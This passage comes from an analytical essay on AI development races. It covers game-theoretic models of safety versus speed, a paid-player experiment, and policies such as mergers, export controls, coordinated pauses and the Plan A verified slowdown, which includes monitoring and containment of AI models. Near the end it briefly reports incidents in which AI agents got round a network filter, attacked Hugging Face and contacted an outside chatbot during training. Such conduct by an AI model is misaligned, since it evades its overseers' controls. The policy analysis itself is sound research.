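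s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, or chooses complete safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader can double its safety level, and the risk falls to 40%. If the two best teams are exactly level and there is any enmity between them, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

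When enmity is low, the follower keeps some precautions because it does not want to cause a disaster itself. A rival that ignored the danger would drop all its precautions, which would limit the leader to a safety level of Δ. The same limit applies when e = 1, so a fully hostile rival constrains the leader exactly as much as a reckless one.

In the original model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. A small extension, which is not in the paper, changes this to k points, where k represents the alignment tax. To win, the follower then has to reduce its safety to s − Δ/k, where s is the leader's safety and Δ is its lead. The leader chooses s = Δ/(ek), so halving the alignment tax would raise its safety as much as doubling its lead would. If the teams are level, Δ is zero, and lowering the tax makes no difference until it reaches zero.

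### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capabilities differ a lot compared with what teams can gain by cutting safety. Extra teams tend to reduce the gap between the top two, which averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. When all capabilities are public, the number of teams affects safety only through this gap.

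The risk also depends on what the teams know. This table applies the paper's formulas to an example with e = 1 and μ = 4.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

Information makes this race more dangerous because it lets teams tell when they need to cut safety. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will take fewer precautions than one that doesn't know its position.

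There are two exceptions. Making every team's capability public can reduce the risk of disaster. With two teams and e and μ both 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability, 67% when all capabilities are public, and 50% when the teams know nothing. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams cut safety under these conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

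Openness fares better in a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, publicly revealing capabilities reduces the risk unless the race is highly competitive and a developer can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners. Secrecy is therefore not generally safer, even in models where developers choose their precautions only once.

The weakest assumption in Armstrong's model is that each developer chooses its level of safety only once. A real developer can change its plans after seeing a rival release an AI model with poor safeguards. It can also offer to be careful for as long as the rival is.

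### Subsidies that close the gap

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer decides how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so two developers with equal performance each have a 50% chance.

This formula explains why close rivals are under the most pressure to move computing power from safety to performance. A 1% improvement in performance adds the most to a developer's chance of winning when two developers are level, about 0.25 percentage points. For a developer that already has a 90% chance, the same improvement adds only 0.09 points.

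The effect of a subsidy depends on θ, the model's measure of the safety tax. Jensen and colleagues compared subsidies for two developers, one twice as productive as the other. A subsidy halved the recipient's price for computing power.

When θ was moderately high, the safest policy was to subsidize only the more productive developer, which made that developer more likely to win and let it spend more on safety. Subsidizing the weaker developer narrowed the gap between them, and the weaker developer still had a strong incentive to neglect safety. When θ was higher still, the safest policy was to subsidize neither.

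A low θ can reverse this. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, but subsidizing the stronger one leaves the weaker one further behind and pushes it to invest less in safety. Closing the gap is then safer if either developer could cause a disaster. If only the winner could cause one, helping the stronger developer is still better unless θ is below −1, which would mean that performance improvements made systems much safer.

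Jensen and colleagues found that a subsidy should go to the more careful developer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer greatly underestimates how hard safety is. If the two disagree only somewhat about how hard it is, subsidizing the careful one can be the worse choice, because the less careful developer may respond by cutting safety and the careful one may not add enough to make up for it.

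Developers may instead differ in how much they fear a disaster. Here, too, it is often safer to subsidize the one that fears it less, because that developer responds more to competition. If it gets ahead, it will feel less pressure to cut safety, while the more fearful developer will not give up much safety to catch up. This is a serious problem for any plan to reduce risk by giving a slightly more careful company a slightly longer lead.

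Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove them in general. The weakest assumption is that the winner's prize is fixed. If a more capable system were worth more, a developer with a long lead might use its spare computing power to improve performance instead of safety. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a big enough subsidy would then not strictly guarantee that disaster is very unlikely, which is their most encouraging result.

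### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that share a fixed amount of resources. Each firm divides its part between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share the same total, they move resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

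They also found that the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns negative above a critical market size, but firms still race.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a firm would gain 20 from winning safely and lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that anyone's AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. Winning is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100, or −4, so the firm would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm faces the same risk with none of the gain, which is worth −20, so it would rather race than let a rival win.

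More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but they make it more dangerous on one side of the critical market size and less dangerous on the other. Limiting resources could therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another. In some circumstances, welfare can improve if firms merge, if they have ways to commit themselves to caution, or if a cautious public project joins the race.

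The fixed pool of resources is probably the weakest assumption. A new AI company often brings new investors and buys additional chips. If it does not take resources from existing firms, it could add to the total spent on both speed and safety.

### Pacing when firms can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms that can keep adjusting to each other would choose *pacing* without a government forcing them to. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

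At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster could happen at any time, and the risk per month can rise as the firm gets further above. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Before any disaster, a firm that develops at full speed adds α to the growth rate of its own profits and subtracts β from the growth rate of its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is greater than β, so both firms gain when they advance together.

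Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their capabilities rise at speed g and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are worth, per unit of present profit,

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they may lose everything in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard, λ_eff, as the constant disaster rate that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the true, changing risk. The value of racing is then

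1 / (r + λ_eff − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means that

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at this point, but racing remains one too.

Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever it does. If both race, the leader's profits grow at α − β. If the leader alone slows to speed g, its profits grow at gα − β, because the rival's progress still costs it the full β. Slowing alone therefore reduces the leader's growth rate by (1 − g)α, which is more than it would lose if both slowed. It will slow alone only if λ_eff is greater than (1 − g)α.

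With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, there are three regions.

| Effective hazard | What the firms may do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pace, since always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

If the effective hazard is 0.9 and r = 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing only 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races would get 0.340 by slowing until the rival caught up and then racing. That is slightly less than it would get by racing immediately, so it races. This is much like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described between states.

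In the middle region, a firm can sustain mutual pacing by threatening to race forever if its rival speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is a reasonable response to a racing rival.

The firms in this model end up level when they pace successfully. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader slows down or stops. The leader will wait only if the frontier is not too far above the safety threshold. Otherwise it would give up too much growth by waiting while remaining exposed to disaster, so it would rather keep racing and stay in front.

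Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the boundaries between the regions fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But the effective hazard can fall too, because racing firms move past the threshold more slowly. So when risk rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Efficient alignment methods let firms stay safe while giving up less speed, but the firms may still need to trust each other to adopt the safe pace.

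The model's weakest assumption is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a leader cannot use its lead to do more alignment work. Another assumption is that both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to exceed it. A real developer that believed the hazard was below the lower boundary would see no reason to pace, even if its rival did.

### Why hidden capability makes pacing harder

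Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that keep each new model to themselves for a fixed time, L, before releasing it. Until then, the rival can't see the model, and it doesn't affect profits or disaster risk.

A firm that has agreed to pace could secretly race during this time and get (1 − g)L ahead before its rival noticed. If the lag were six months and g were 0.5, its lead would equal three months of progress at full speed. The rival could race in response, but it would not catch up.

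If the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, the firms will not pace, however short the lag. If it is at or above the upper boundary, pacing is possible at any lag. In between, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary. With the numbers used above and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. Firms that think the danger is only just great enough to justify pacing need to see each other's work almost immediately.

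Armstrong and his colleagues found that information usually increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it supports restraint. The findings differ mostly because of what a developer can do with the information. In a single round, a developer can use it only to judge how much safety to give up. In a continuing race, the developer can also detect that a rival has broken a promise and respond. A continuing race better describes companies that release several models a year, but the end of a very fast takeoff could be more like a single round, with no time for a response to matter.

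### Three laboratories with a common rule or without one

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much a race might shorten takeoff. Takeoff here runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three laboratories each use 5% of their computing power for safety and choose how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. If the laboratories slow down, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level.

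A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the future value of all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win it. A laboratory that finishes a year before two rivals who finish together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

Gan calculates how much a further month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. A total hazard of 1% means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. If all three laboratories had to follow a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because that is the monthly discount rate. A laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove together, so the reduction from a month's delay by all three would have to be three times as large, or 0.75%. The laboratory would also be less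 likely to win the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points. The total, about 8.3%, is 33 times what the laboratories would accept under a common rule.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
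| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If one laboratory adopted the common rule alone, it would cut its research to 0.06%. The other two would slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop is about 27% of what a rule for all three would achieve. With a smaller prize, the rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

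The 18 months and the 75% risk come from an example in the AI 2040 scenario. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose how strongly speed affects the prize so that the model would produce that share. The 69 months is a result of the model. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. But if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race with any plausible effect of speed on the prize. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than their size.

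Better safety research reduces the risk in this model, but the laboratories respond by racing faster. If each month of safety work taught them 25% more, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept their old pace. But they would increase capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Forcing them all to spend 25% on safety similarly leads them to put everything else into capability research, leaving a 54% risk. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

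### Publishing every discovery

Gan also considered the case where every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. The laboratories would then advance together, so none could get ahead by working faster. Each would also account for the full effect of its research on the shared hazard. In equilibrium, they would choose the same average pace as under a common rule.

This requires laboratories to publish everything immediately. A laboratory that published two months late would have a two-month head start, and one that kept some of its work secret would again have a private reason to speed up. Gan also leaves out foreign developers, who could read the same findings. Publication could therefore end the race among three careful laboratories while allowing an incautious rival to build a dangerous system sooner. If there are many such rivals, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit.

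If each new laboratory adds its own hazard to the total, the incentive to race can weaken once there are more than three laboratories, and each may do less capability research. Total risk still rose in the cases Gan tested, which had up to five laboratories. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors, Gan let each new laboratory bring its own computing power, so the two models support the same warning about fragmentation in different ways.

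The weakest assumption in Gan's model is that each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole of takeoff. At full speed, three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three of the 18 months, so a real laboratory might race for most of that time and then slow down, roughly as Carlsmith suggested when he wrote about pausing in a "sweet spot". Gan's laboratories also start level, so the model does not show how a laboratory with an existing lead would behave.

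### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them to play technology companies in a simple race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did.

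The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won a prize worth £2. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. This risk was greater the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that the higher risk would make people more careful. Players with a maximum risk of 10% chose it 64% of the time, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. The results also did not support the prediction that people's willingness to gamble in a separate task would affect their choices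 in the race.

The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis. If both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, the chance of an unsafe choice would rise from 50% to 57%. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates instead suggested that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is therefore weak.

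The opponent's last move was a better predictor. For a player who had just chosen safe development and was in an average position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 83% higher if the opponent had just made an unsafe move, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to 65% (p = 0.002). This fits Fudenberg and Koh's idea that a firm will race if its rival does, although the experiment did not establish that one choice caused the other.

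It also did not test how people behave when everyone shares the danger. An unsafe choice could eventually hurt the player who made it, but it could not wipe out the opponent's earnings. People might be more careful if one player's recklessness could ruin both, or less careful if they thought the other player would ruin them anyway.

### Whether level rivals are less safe

In most of these models, close competition is dangerous when a small reduction in safety can decide who wins. In Armstrong's model, evenly matched teams take no precautions, and in Jensen's, evenly matched developers gain the most from moving resources to performance. The laboratories in Gan's model are also evenly matched, and their race speeds up when a fourth joins.

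The models differ on whether evenly matched developers can be safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can be safe if the danger is great enough and each can see when the other speeds up. In Gan's model, laboratories can be safe if they all have to follow a common rule, or if they share every discovery. In all of these cases, a developer gains little by trying to get ahead. Being evenly matched is much more dangerous when a developer can secretly get ahead or can win before anyone has time to respond.

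The models also differ on the value of a long lead. In Armstrong's model the leader uses a long lead to be safer, but in Fudenberg and Koh's the leader may keep racing if it is already far above the safety threshold. In Jensen's model, one developer's long lead can make the other less safe, which matters if both could cause a disaster. But a clear lead can also make an agreement easier. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader offers some of its technology to a rival that agrees to leave the race. The leader has a reason to offer this only if the rival is not too close.

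Almost all of these results depend on rivals understanding the danger and wanting to avoid it. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to join in pacing or to hold back when it could win by cutting safety.

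## Ways to lengthen the lead or share the cost

If an alignment method takes longer than a developer's lead allows, researchers can try to make the method faster. Companies and governments can also try to give the developer more time by merging projects, slowing rivals down, or making all developers bear the same costs.

In the earlier example of a leader with one incautious rival, a seven-month lead, about the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models, was just enough for three months of alignment work, a two-month pivotal act and a two-month margin. Each extra month would let the leader accept roughly another 50 percentage points of running overhead.

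### Merging projects

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but suggested that the promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

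A merger between two careful projects leaves any incautious rivals in place, so it lengthens the usable lead only if the merged project reaches the dangerous level sooner than either would have alone. Suppose two equal companies pool their chips, doubling the computing power available for one system. If the computing power it requires halves every two months, they can build it two months earlier, and the leader in the example could then accept a running cost of 100%. If it halves every six months, they gain six months and the leader could accept 300%. They would lose some of this time combining their staff and code.

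The gain could be larger if incautious companies also joined and had to follow the merged project's rules. In the earlier example, the leader could expect the first of eight incautious rivals to catch up in three months. If four of those rivals joined the leader, it could expect the first of the remaining four to catch up in six months.

OpenAI's Charter leaves the company to judge whether another project deserves its help. Managers who believe their own company is the most careful will usually conclude that the others should be helping them. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had almost identical scores on Epoch's index, and they kept competing.

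A government could instead force the leading Western companies to merge. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed this in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Forethought, 2024), mainly because it would concentrate power. While several companies have similar AI, each limits what the others can do with theirs. The leaders of a single project would have no domestic competitor and might use the AI to take control of their own country. Hadshar and Davidson also doubted that a merger would reduce racing overall. Western companies would stop racing each other, but China might speed up in response to what looked like a bid for dominance, or try the kind of sabotage described earlier.

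Supporters of a merger can answer that a government could inspect one project more easily than six, and could make promises to China on its behalf. This is a good answer if courts, legislators or foreign inspectors have real authority over the project. Without that authority, a merger might add several months for alignment work and leave a handful of people with an aligned AI that nobody else could restrain.

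### Slowing rivals down

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this policy partly to a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes democracies' substantial lead in computing power to the controls and to American and allied innovation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

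Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, testified to the US Senate that computing power is the only area in which China meaningfully lags. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese companies, especially start-ups, are also short of money. The chip controls therefore probably explain much but not all of the American lead.

The Institute for Progress calculated a 13-month lead for the United States from computing power alone. If stopping distillation, smuggling and theft gave the country that lead, the leader in the example could accept a running cost of 300% instead of zero, or keep the running cost at zero and spend nine months on alignment work instead of three.

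Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for most of the measures this would require. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and secret algorithms, and stronger action against distillation. He argues that the resulting lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully.

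This argument is about the lead over China, but American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei himself observes in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If one of them is incautious and three months behind, the leader's usable lead is less than three months, however far behind China is. Export controls can allow time for slower alignment only if the United States also restrains its own companies, and Amodei accepts this and wants both.

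Export controls may also make China more hostile and encourage it to build its own chip industry. But they may make an agreement more likely, because a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept a tie. Which effect is larger depends on whether China's leaders believe the United States would settle for a tie.

In June 2026, the US government used its export powers against the leader, Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes a private letter from the Commerce Department that restricted access to Claude Fable 5 for foreigners, including those living in the United States. The government had apparently heard that people could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline three days after releasing it. The government can evidently halt a leading company's sales of a model within a day, but the letter did not prevent Anthropic from training its next one.

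Anthropic is also making its models harder to steal. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems, and is replacing other companies' software with its own.

### Giving alignment methods away

When a developer publishes an alignment method, its rivals don't have to pay to invent it, so they may use a method they would never have developed themselves. The research can therefore be very slow, as long as the leader has the time and money for it and the result is quick to apply. Sharing does much less to reduce running costs. If the method doubles the cost of operating a system, every developer that adopts it keeps paying double.

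*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its published methods and responsible practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

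Some alignment methods also make a model more useful, as InstructGPT's customers found, so a company that publishes them may give away part of its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic pushes other companies to race faster by trying to stay ahead of them. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that the leading company has the most influence over the others. He also says that a company can have some of this influence while behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to compete for first place.

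There is some evidence that companies copy each other. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Mowshowitz found that neither company has yet given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Giving evaluators this access shortens a company's lead very little, and rivals would presumably be slower to copy a practice that delayed every model by three months.

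### Slowing down together

If every developer pauses for the same length of time, the gaps between them stay the same. The leader in the example could then spend an extra year on alignment and still be seven months ahead. *Coordinated Pausing* considers how AI companies could pause together when one of them discovers that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

UA.News reports that a joint slowdown by competing AI companies might count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether the law would allow it. A government could avoid this problem by ordering all its companies to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules, before there is any treaty.

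President Trump opposes a slowdown because foreign rivals might catch up. MTS Live's *America First* replies, as Kokotajlo did, that Chinese developers might slow down too. It also suggests that American companies could keep most of their lead by delaying the release of new capabilities while continuing to work internally. The newsletter calls this speculation. Delaying only releases would defeat the purpose of a slowdown if the greatest danger came from models inside the companies.

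### A verified slowdown by the United States and China

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes slowing AI development in both countries at once. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, but thinks it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, an agreement between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work between governments that do not trust each other. The governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them. They then find the existing chips, mainly through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, which is too high to hide. They move these chips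 to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring equipment for these sites does not exist yet and would take one to two years to develop.

Companies also have to make their research ideas public. Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI, says that this would stop a company from hiding a dangerous breakthrough, or a government from secretly training an AI to be loyal to it.

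From the early 2030s, the two countries let companies train more capable AI, but only up to a ceiling that both raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Because the developers do not assume that these AIs are aligned, they keep them in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and have other AIs and people monitor them. Around 2040, once the developers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and nobody builds superintelligence until after that.

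This plan leaves room for extremely inefficient alignment. If all the checking made the expert-level AIs ten times slower, an overhead of 900%, they would still do as much work in five years as unchecked AIs could do in six months. The slower system would not put its owner at a disadvantage, since the other country would have to follow the same rules. Greenblatt, whom the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists as an author, had earlier estimated a low risk of an AI takeover under his own similar plan, but only if governments adopted it.

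The scenario is weaker evidence that the United States and China would agree. It is meant to portray other countries realistically, but it assumes that the United States makes only good choices. Its explanation for China's agreement is that China also fears losing control of AI and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. The United States would have to give up a race it expected to win, to avoid a danger that its president has publicly played down.

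### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The group's plan gives this as one reason not to wait much beyond 2040.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a secret project has 1.5% of the computing power that a dangerous system would require today. The requirement would have to halve about six times before the project could build one. MIRI estimates that it halves every two months, so this would take only about a year. For it to take ten years, each halving would have to take about 20 months. The agreement must therefore slow research on algorithms by a large factor, as well as count chips.

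A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a similar objection, expecting researchers to discover and publish a much more efficient algorithm that people could run on modest hardware. To prevent this, the commenter would restrict knowledge of advanced AI to researchers with security clearance and make it a serious crime for them to share it. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A already tries hard to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power for experiments. If so, controlling the chips would also slow the research.

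If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as the commenter wanted, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could then run it on a few computers hidden from the other. Open research would also help a secret project, which would get every published improvement without doing the research itself.

Even if the monitoring works, somebody has to decide what the results mean. Algorism points out that most of the disasters in the scenario come from people, such as regulators who defer to companies or leaders who explain away a warning. To discourage cheating, the plan puts each country's newest data centres where the other could reach them if the agreement collapsed. That may well deter a government from deliberately breaking the deal, but it would not correct an official who sincerely believed that an unsafe AI was safe.

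### A longer halt

Researchers at MIRI want to stop AI development sooner and for longer. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to accept monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research that could make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

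A halt lasting decades would remove almost any limit on how long alignment research could take. But researchers would have to work without the expert-level AIs that Plan A relies on, and they couldn't study much more capable models. Like MIRI's leaders, a participant in the AI 2040 discussion wanted to use such a pause to enhance human intelligence. One of the scenario's authors thought it very unlikely that most people would be much more intelligent even in 60 years, though a small group might be.

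Plan A's inspectors would mostly watch data centres the size of small cities, whereas MIRI's would also have to find groups of chips that fit in a single cabinet. But anyone who cheated under MIRI's plan would start much further from a dangerous system. Under Plan A, both countries already have expert-level AI by the mid-2030s, so a government that broke the agreement might need only a short time to go further. MIRI's restrictions on research would also help to stop a hidden project from benefiting from better algorithms. However, if the halt left few large data centres anywhere, a hidden stock of chips that would be trivial under Plan A might be among the largest in the world.

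A longer agreement also has more time to fail. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms might let an ordinary university laboratory train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not watch every laboratory. A halt postpones this weak-actor deadline, described earlier, only to the extent that it slows progress in chips and algorithms.

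One participant in the discussion preferred a middle option, in which governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue, slowed by the shortage. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project itself calls a long halt a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Plan A looks better if expert-level AIs can do alignment research safely and agreements tend to collapse, while a halt looks better if those AIs would be too dangerous to use and governments could keep the halt going for decades.

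### What developers did in 2026

Developers have so far slowed down by weeks or months. Anthropic previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, it no longer promises to do so unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

This condition makes some sense, because a company that stops while a reckless rival is a week behind protects hardly anyone. In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory achieved only about a quarter as much as a rule for all three would. But a company that is rarely more than a few months ahead may never consider its lead significant, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

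Anthropic may have given up more by delaying a product than by pausing any training. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead of several months. A company that delays a release loses sales and lets competitors catch up with its public models, but it can still use the model for its own research, so it may lose much less of its lead in capability.

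Both companies also interrupted training in the second half of the year.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems and monitor them better |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, August | Training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | To improve alignment and security |
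| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent had got round a network filter |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | To protect the weights and improve alignment |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's August explanation that testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. A month earlier, the company had discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The September pause followed another escape, in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It was evidently willing to lose time after something went wrong. Anthropic's November delay is a little more encouraging, because Amodei said no particular incident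 had caused it.

By then there was a public campaign for a slowdown. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He had not supported a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

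An extra one or two years for everybody would cover the delay of more than a year that Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo expected. No measured lead is nearly that long. But Amodei wanted developers to get this time through coordination, without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. His essay is therefore better evidence of willingness to slow down together than to use up a lead.

Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold what they developed. Demis Hassabis linked the proposal to his own idea for a standards body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

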